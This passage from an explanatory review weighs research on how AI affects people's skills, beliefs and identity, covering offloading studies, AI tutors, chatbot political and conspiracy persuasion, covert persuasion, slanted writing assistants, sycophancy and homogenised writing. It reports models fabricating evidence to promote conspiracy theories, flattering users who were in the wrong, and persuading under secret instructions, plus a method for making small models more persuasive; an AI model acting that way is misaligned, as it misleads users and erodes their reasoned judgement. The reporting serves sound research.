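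Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults to test whether a few minutes of AI help makes people less willing to work alone. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, and half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. The third experiment repeated this with reading comprehension.

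| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but participants with AI could pass by copying its answers even if they couldn't do fractions. The experiment therefore excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, which left more weak participants among the AI users. The second experiment tested everyone before giving any of them AI, and it excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping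 was no longer statistically significant.

The effect on reading was larger, and that experiment also tested people beforehand, so the basic finding holds up. But it isn't clear that anyone lost ability, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just done eleven problems by themselves and seen the right answer after each mistake, so they were better practised. Up to half of each gap may also come from people giving up, since skipped problems count as unsolved.

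Participants received the same pay whether or not they gave up. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Annoyance at losing a useful tool could have the same effect for a few minutes. The experiments ended immediately afterwards, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. If people continue to expect quick answers, this could do more harm than the loss of any particular skill, because learning almost anything requires persistence.

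A much more famous study, by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, claimed to see reduced effort in the brain. The researchers asked 54 people to write essays over three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while electrodes on their scalps recorded electrical activity. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Some of these differences remained when they wrote without help, which the researchers called "cognitive debt".

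Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise serious doubts about that interpretation. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. The original team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without making clear how it had guarded against chance findings. The team counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't show that a brain was less active overall. The original paper also reports one result from the fourth session twice, with opposite directions.

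Even if ChatGPT users did have weaker connections, Stanković and colleagues point out that this could reflect a different strategy or a shift of attention rather than less thinking. They also note that people who used the search engine could quote their essays as well as people who had no help, which counts against the idea that handing over mental work always builds up a debt. The study is reasonable evidence that people who have ChatGPT help write an essay know the essay less well, but very weak evidence of lasting change to their brains.

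Surveys of people at work cover real tasks but rely on what people say about themselves. Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin, who cite this survey, caution that it can't establish what AI causes. Workers may also be right to put less effort into a routine email. Gerlich studied 666 people and found that those who used AI more had lower critical thinking scores, especially the young, according to *PAUSE*. This could be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

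People use most tools to save effort, so a drop in effort isn't bad in itself. It becomes a problem if they can't tell when a task needs more effort, or won't make that effort.

### AI that makes people do the work

Some of the same research shows how AI can be designed to reduce these harms. Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high school students one of two versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, students who practised with AI did worse when they later worked alone, but a version that guided students through a problem partly prevented this. Both versions used the same model, so the difference came from the designers' instructions.

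Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, survey research on AI systems built as tutors. They report modest but measurable gains in learning, and sometimes substantial ones when the design follows research on how people learn. Such a tutor withholds the answer at first, asks the student to recall what they know, and gives feedback on their attempt. An ordinary chatbot answers at once, so the student reads a solution instead of working one out. Of 49 secondary school students whose essays the team analysed, 39 linked reliance on AI to less thinking, and 26 described features that would support their thinking. The essays record opinions, not test results, but they suggest that some students would accept a chatbot that doesn't answer at once.

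*AI Cosmos* (2026) compared an AI system designed for learning with a plain AI assistant. People who used the learning system gained more, by a bit over half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The system also did better than a chatbot acting as a teacher, but that small difference could be due to chance. These comparisons show that design matters, but because both were with other AI systems, they don't show that AI teaches better than a book or a human teacher.

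AI may also help beginners to develop a skill that experts risk losing. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better examinations than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. But it is plausible that the software helped, because marking a polyp that a beginner has overlooked shows them what to look for next time. Beginners still have to carry out the examination themselves, whereas a student who has a chatbot write an essay doesn't practise writing it.

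How people use a general assistant may matter as much as its design. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted most of them into six groups by how they used it.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
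| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last three groups did about as well as people without AI, or better. The two programmers in the last row let the AI write their code, as the four in the first row did, but then spent a few more minutes making sure they understood it. Liu and colleagues found something similar with fractions. People who said they had asked mainly for hints later solved 76% of the problems alone, almost the same as people who had never had AI, while those who said they had asked for answers solved 65%.

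These figures can't show that asking better questions caused better learning, because people chose how to use the AI. The keenest learners may ask the most questions. In the fractions experiment, people who had AI available but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the group that never had it, which suggests they were unusually able or motivated. An experiment could test for causation by randomly limiting some people to asking for hints.

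It is also uncertain whether people would choose the more demanding kind of AI outside an experiment. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they had mainly asked for answers. The researchers doubt that a tutoring mode would help much while an instant answer is always available. A school can require students to use the tutor, but Dana can switch to a competing chatbot that gives her the answer immediately.

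### Trials that could settle the question

No single trial could settle all of this, because losing a skill, failing to learn it and trying less need different tests. Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in an order decided by chance. To test for loss of skill, a good trial might recruit 40 colonoscopy centres that don't yet use AI and randomly choose 20 to get it now while the others wait a year. All 40 would keep doing some examinations without AI. A busy winter or a change in patients that lowered detection would affect both groups.

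After a year, the first 20 centres would switch their AI off for several months. If their detection rate recovered within days, the doctors had probably just been paying less attention. A slow recovery would suggest that they had lost skill and regained it through practice. The researchers would also need to record how long each doctor spent looking.

Such a trial would have to be large. It would need about 820 unassisted examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half that size. The real numbers would be higher, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. Budzyń and colleagues note that many studies of everyday practice have found no benefit from AI, which makes withholding it from some patients easier to defend.

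A trial of how AI affects learning could assign whole classes to an ordinary chatbot, an AI tutor that makes students try first, or no AI for a full school year. Supervised tests at the end of the year and again some months later would show whether any difference lasts. Some of the tests should allow AI, since a student who will always have it may reasonably care most about how well they can do with it. In another part of the tests, students should have to learn something new without help, to see whether they still persist when a problem is hard.

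None of the studies so far measures the kind of judgement that Dana needed when she wondered whether her manager was pushing her out. No test can confirm a manager's motives the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma. Researchers could instead use old workplace disputes in which the facts eventually came out. Participants would spend six months with or without a chatbot's advice on their own problems, then read one side's account of a dispute, say how sure they were about the other person's motives, and decide what else they wanted to know. The results might even favour AI if the chatbot had kept asking what the manager would say and people had learned to ask that themselves.

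## Whether AI changes what people believe without good reasons

Dana's chatbot made her more certain that her manager was trying to push her out of her job. Whether this reduced her autonomy depends on how the chatbot did it. If it had asked who now ran her old projects, and she had found that her manager had reassigned them all, she would have had a better reason for her belief. If it had instead invented a company policy, praised her for seeing through people, or left out every innocent explanation, she might have been just as certain without a good reason. The disputed question is which of these usually happens when AI changes someone's mind.

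Many persuasion experiments measure only how far opinions move. Alone, they can't show whether people had good reasons to change their minds, because a lie can move opinions as far as a sound argument. Researchers can learn more by also checking the AI's claims, testing whether it still persuades people when it gives no evidence, or having it argue for something false. Experiments with flattery and hidden slant test whether people respond to something other than the merits of a case. Records of real conversations show what people encounter in practice, but seldom what they believe afterwards.

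### Political persuasion

The largest experiments took place in the United Kingdom. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each model was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

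The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although the latter two were probably much larger models. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so a group that had moved 10 points would still be about four points from where it started.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting up to 27%. These percentages are relative increases in how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, not in how many people changed their minds. If a model normally moves opinions by 6 points, a 51% gain brings that to about 9. A small open-weight Llama model improved by roughly this much. Better prompting raised the shift from 8.3 points to 10.6.

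The method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the second model selected the one it rated most persuasive. This made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore wouldn't need a leading company's best model. They also wouldn't need much information about each target, because giving models personal details about the user added less than half a point to their persuasive effect.

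The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, but the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive version would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and 15 or 16 accurate claims instead of about five.

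The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, having more false ones didn't increase persuasion. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence, which they have little chance to check in nine minutes.

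The same pattern appeared when Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI canvassers during the 2025 Canadian national election and Polish presidential election. The canvassers were far less persuasive when they couldn't make factual claims, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report in *Just the Facts*. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which draws on 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, found that AI changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did, including professional canvassers. The AI's arguments may have been better, so this result shows how much influence AI could have but not whether that influence is legitimate.

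### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best evidence that AI can give people good reasons comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked believers to describe a theory and explain why they found it convincing. A chatbot then replied to those reasons with counterevidence. Belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional or social needs and that evidence would hardly affect them.

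*Just the Facts* repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans, removing one feature at a time to find out what mattered. In the standard version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. When the AI had to persuade people without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Announcing the AI's aim in advance, calling the conversation a debate or halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, compared with 1.4 points among people who had discussed something unrelated. A single tailored message had about 79% of the full effect.

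These results suggest that believers were responding mainly to evidence. Deference to a machine doesn't explain them well either, because in a separate study by Boissin and colleagues, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much. However, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than half the standard effect, so warmth or fluency may have had a smaller effect that it missed. Most people also changed their minds only partly. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it afterwards.

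The same ability can be used to spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The models were allowed to make things up, except in the third row of this table.

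| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
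| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false, yet when the model did not have to be accurate, people moved about as far towards them as away from them. A person who believes fabricated evidence may be reasoning as well as anyone could in the circumstances. The chatbot supplied the bad reasons, and the person has no easy way to tell that they are bad.

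Developers can change this. Telling the AI to be accurate removed about two-thirds of its power to promote a theory and hardly affected its power to debunk one, partly because the model didn't argue for the theory at all in about 15% of these conversations. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

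Accurate claims can also mislead. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, it still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. A chatbot might truthfully mention that a government once experimented on its citizens in secret, but leave out that this has nothing to do with the trails behind aircraft. A fact-checker checking each line might find nothing to correct in that conversation, or in one where a chatbot told Dana only the sinister explanations for her manager's behaviour.

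Belief dropped below its starting level after a second conversation in which a new instance of the standard model rebutted the false claims. But the correction came immediately, and outside an experiment nobody arranges one. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Debunking cut the share of participants who would post in support of their theory by 24 percentage points, while promoting the theory raised it by no more than 9 points. If this caution holds outside experiments, it should slow what the UN Panel calls epistemic erosion.

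### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged a conversation about the disputed subject. A company that wanted to secretly influence its users would have to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it and risk suspicion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into conversation. The rest kept the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

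Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. For comparison, Velez and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.45 across nine trials of conversations about conspiracy theories. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

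Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The estimated effect on those who received the arguments was still only 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument, and people who saw more of these remarks were no more persuaded. Some participants also noticed the persuasion, and on average the group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and was less willing to keep using it.

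Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that users and regulators could then respond. They also point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly. These audits would also help regulators enforce legal bans on manipulation. But the experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be persuasive. Even a shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close election.

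The result is less reassuring about personal advice. Elections and voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, but people who want advice about a partner or a boss raise the subject themselves. In an earlier part of the same project, which is closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to half of them. The attitudes of that half shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

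### Writing assistants with a slant

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Independent judges found that this slant affected the opinions in the posts, and it also affected the writers' answers in a survey afterwards. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), writers are often unaware of this kind of influence. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) notes that longer suggestions may have a stronger effect on the opinions people express.

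The suggestions may have contained good points that the writers hadn't thought of, in which case the writers may have changed their minds for good reasons. But the assistant offered good points for only one side, and writers who didn't realise this had no reason to look for points on the other side. By Christman's test, someone who would have rejected the suggestions if they had known about the slant has reason to doubt that the resulting opinion is their own.

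People sometimes accept a distortion they know about. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers saw the same writers as more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI. Many writers objected to some of these changes, yet still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. They may have thought it was better written, and it can be reasonable to accept some distortion for that. But their readers had no say in the choice, and AI writing persuaded readers more when it distorted more.

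Warnings may help people resist open persuasion by AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views, and found that it gave them some protection. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, people who knew that the AI wanted to change their minds about a conspiracy theory were persuaded about as much as everyone else. Perhaps the evidence was good enough to persuade them despite their suspicion. Ideally, a warning would help people reject false claims without making them less willing to accept true ones, so researchers need to test warnings on both.

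### When the chatbot takes your side

Flattery is harder to judge than a false claim, because a fact-checker can rarely look up whether someone "did the right thing". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across their tests, 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had said yes. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Newer models have since replaced some of those in the study, including GPT-4o.

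The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of them had a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the others had one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot agreed with them felt about one point more in the right than the others did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to mend the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved.

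The agreeing chatbot took the other person's perspective into account less often, but participants rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Many described it as objective or fair. In another experiment, participants read a reply and were told it came from either a person or an AI. They thought less of the advice when told it came from an AI, but agreement affected their judgement just as much.

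A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives no evidence about who is right, so people who became more certain because it agreed with them did so without a good reason. The disapproving chatbot was also following instructions, so its disapproval wasn't evidence either. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Without one, it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain.

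In the two experiments with invented conflicts, the Reddit community had judged the person in each story to be in the wrong, so the AI's agreement moved participants away from that consensus. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, and some people may have had nothing to apologise for. All three experiments measured what people thought and intended straight afterwards, not whether they later made peace.

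### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can show that AI is able to distort people's beliefs, but not how often it does so when nobody has told it to. Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude gives the best available estimate. By their definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. The researchers rated the potential for each at several levels.

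| Level | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | The AI lets a small factual error pass | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion | The user asks for advice on minor decisions |
| Moderate | The AI supports a questionable belief | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user regularly hands over significant decisions |
| Severe | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | The user leaves moral judgement to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

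Severe ratings were rarer for value judgements and actions than for beliefs (0.076%), but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Milder ratings were more common for actions than for beliefs. The researchers looked more closely at 13,172 conversations with at least moderate potential to distort actions (about 0.9% of the sample) and 7,200 with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs (about 0.5%).

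Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of Claude conversations. If a service with similar users handled 10 million conversations a day, it would have 4,800 such conversations a day, or about 1.75 million a year. The number of people would be smaller, since one person can have many such conversations.

The true rate could be higher, because someone who acts on a false belief may never come back to tell the chatbot. It could also be lower, because a language model did the rating, and a few mistakes make a large difference when cases are this rare. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for about 40% of the 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers warn against treating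 their figures as precise. They also saw each conversation in isolation and studied only one company's chatbot.

The definition differs from epistemic autonomy because it depends on whether a belief is accurate, not on whether the person has good reasons for it. If Dana's manager really was pushing her out, her belief was accurate and, on this definition, didn't disempower her, even if she held it only because the chatbot kept agreeing. A careful person can also have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be false.

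In most conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, users asked the AI for confirmation, got it and built further on it, and the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users rarely tested their beliefs against reality. So the AI seldom introduced an idea to a passive user, which fits the finding that outright fabrication was rare. A friend asked the same leading questions might also agree at first, but would probably tire of it well before the end of a long conversation.

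Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Among these, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may be due more to changes in who gave ratings, or in how openly they discussed their troubles, than to changes in the chatbot. Conversations with this potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or wording against their own values, probably because many already regretted it.

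Users' ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot has misled them, and companies have used such ratings in training. To see what effect this might have, the team tested a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. They invented 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, and used the model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each. The chosen replies took over the user's judgement about as often as replies picked at random. Training with this preference model probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't correct it either.

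## Whether AI makes people more alike or changes how they see themselves

Dana could have good reasons for everything she believes and still end up writing, and perhaps thinking, like everyone else who uses her chatbot. Researchers can measure the loss of an identity only indirectly, through narrower things that it ought to affect, and they have studied some of these much more than others.

| Part of the worry | What researchers can measure | How much they have studied it |
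|---|---|---|
| People write and think alike | How similar different people's texts and ideas are | Many experiments, mostly on short pieces |
| Languages and cultural styles fade | How well AI works in each language, and whether people go on using the language | A good deal on how well AI works, little on use |
| Chatbots take the place of people | Attachment, loneliness and time spent with others | Several randomised trials of a month or less |
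| People understand themselves differently | How they explain their values and decisions before and after using AI | Very little |

Only the last row deals with narrative identity itself. Someone could write exactly like her colleagues and still know perfectly well who she is.

### Better stories, less variety

In an influential early study published in 2024, Doshi and Hauser had people write stories, some of them with ideas from a language model. The ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more alike, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference.

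An invented example shows how AI can improve stories on average while making them more alike. Ten people each write a story about a lighthouse. Working alone, they produce ten different plots, and readers give the stories an average of 5 out of 10. Then all ten ask the same chatbot for ideas. Six use its suggestion that the keeper is a ghost, and the other four keep their own plots. The average rises to 6, and no writer is worse off. But an editor collecting the stories now has five plots instead of ten, and if she picks two stories at random, there is a one in three chance that both keepers are ghosts. The writers would not notice the overlap, because each has seen only their own story.

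Other kinds of writing show the same pattern. Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, or with a model further trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model were less varied. Such training may steer a model towards a few safe answers. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a language model felt more productive, but their ideas became more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) attributes this kind of convergence to the model's tendency to propose similar ideas to different users.

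### Who has the idea

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether it matters when people get help from AI. They asked 644 people to invent metaphors for experiences such as their most boring class or their messiest room, and briefly explain each one. Some worked without AI. Others saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. The rest had to think of their own metaphor and got AI suggestions only for the explanation. About half the participants were native English speakers, and the others had 34 native languages between them.

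To measure variety, the researchers used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They then compared each metaphor's list, *a*, with the average list, *b*, of all the other metaphors on the same topic in the same condition:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction. A lower average means a more varied collection.

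| How people wrote | Native English speakers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

People's metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. When AI only helped people explain their own metaphors, the metaphors became hardly any more alike, but the explanations became more similar in style.

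Without AI, the non-native speakers produced a more varied collection than the native speakers. When AI suggested the metaphors, the gap almost disappeared, but the experiment was too imprecise to establish that AI had narrowed it.

A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing who had used AI. AI ideas raised scores for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points out of 100. They also raised scores for novelty and surprise by about 5 points for native speakers' metaphors, but not significantly for non-native speakers'. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI improves the weakest work and does little for the best. The non-native speakers' novelty scores fit this conclusion, but the native speakers' most original metaphors also improved, though somewhat less than their least original ones.

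A writer who wants a good score therefore has a reason to accept the AI's ideas, even though doing so makes the collection worse. The doctors in Acemoglu and colleagues' model face a similar conflict.

The participants wrote one-line metaphors in a paid task that took about 20 minutes, and someone who accepts a suggestion to get the job done may have the same tastes afterwards. The experiment didn't test whether their later work without AI was also more alike, as it would be if AI had changed the writers themselves. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that experiments also tend to leave a person in charge of the writing, whereas AI increasingly does most of the work and a person contributes at one stage. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examines the same question for agents that carry out whole scientific studies. If many researchers' agents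 pick the same method, their results may agree only because they share a mistake.

### Languages and cultural styles

In 2025 Agarwal and co-authors had Indian and American participants write with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. This change matters more for identity than a repeated ghost story does, because people often use style to show where they come from.

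The UN Panel warns that models trained on the same large collections of data tend to reflect dominant languages and points of view. Even models built on dozens of languages perform well in only a few, and recent studies suggest that the gap between dominant and neglected languages isn't narrowing. The Panel estimates that over 1,000 languages that developers neglect already have the social, economic and digital foundations for AI to work in them.

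Suppose a student in Asmara speaks Tigrinya at home. Her chatbot writes excellent English and poor Tigrinya, so she asks her questions in English. When her sister gets married, she drafts the speech in English too, then translates it herself. Each choice makes sense, and nobody has told her to give up her language. But she now has fewer occasions to find a Tigrinya phrase for something new, and her family's jokes may not work when translated from English. If most of her generation did the same, people could end up using Tigrinya for fewer things, even if just as many still spoke it.

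The Panel's figures don't show that this is already happening, because they describe how well AI serves speakers of a language, not whether those speakers stop using it. Schooling, migration and the job market also push people towards dominant languages, so a study of AI's effect would have to compare similar communities with better and worse AI in their own language.

Better AI could help such languages. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native speakers with AI chose to use it in their own language and have their answers translated at the end. Their metaphors were the most varied among those with AI. The difference was small, and people who chose their own language may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, someone who thinks in Tigrinya plausibly has different comparisons to draw on, and the student could keep them if she wrote the speech in Tigrinya and then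 had her chatbot translate it.

### Television, randomness and choice

Newspapers, radio and television made cultures more alike long before chatbots existed, by giving millions of people the same stories and catchphrases. An experiment that compares AI users with people writing unaided can't show that AI has a stronger effect than television had.

But television mostly affects what people take in. Viewers still had to find their own words when they wrote to a friend about a programme, and a chatbot can supply those too. However, a chatbot can also give every user a different answer, which a broadcaster can't. AI could therefore make culture more or less uniform than television did, depending on how developers build it and how people use it.

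Developers might be able to make models' writing more varied. Dong and Yakura tested this by having three models imitate the people in their experiment, using details such as age, education and native language. Every collection of AI writing was less varied than every human one, including the one that people had written with AI ideas. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was about 75% as varied as people writing without AI. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, helped only up to a point. Only one configuration got past that point, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

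That result covers only three models, and companies have released stronger ones since. A chatbot could also avoid making its users alike without imitating a whole population, by asking for a user's own idea before offering any or by deliberately offering different ideas to different people. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares a single general assistant with a pair of specialised ones, because several assistants might show writers a wider range of possibilities but might also distract them. Dong and Yakura cite research finding that different companies' models give very similar replies to open-ended requests, so spreading users across companies may help less than one would expect.

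People also adopt AI's style because they like it. Many of the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning how it had changed their opinions. A non-native speaker may feel that AI lets her sound in English the way she sounds to herself, and it would be odd to tell her she had lost her identity.

Writers' freedom to choose is a good answer to the charge that AI takes something from the individual writer, but it doesn't restore variety to the collection, since all ten lighthouse writers chose freely. It is also a weaker answer when the options are poor. Agarwal and co-authors' Indian participants could reject any suggestion, but their acceptance of Western phrasing would be better evidence of their preferences if the AI had offered equally good suggestions in Indian styles.

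### Attachment and loneliness

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those with an AI companion must have had human friends too. Among those with AI friends, almost half of the Australians rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles.

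People who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup warns that this doesn't show why. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may keep people from seeing their friends, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both the loneliness and the AI use.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were heavily involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. Although the study followed people over time, it measured all three of these at the same survey, so any of them could have influenced the others. Involvement at the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, and its indirect link, through continued involvement, was very small.

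Only experiments can separate these explanations. The best known, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. It had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to type or to speak with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

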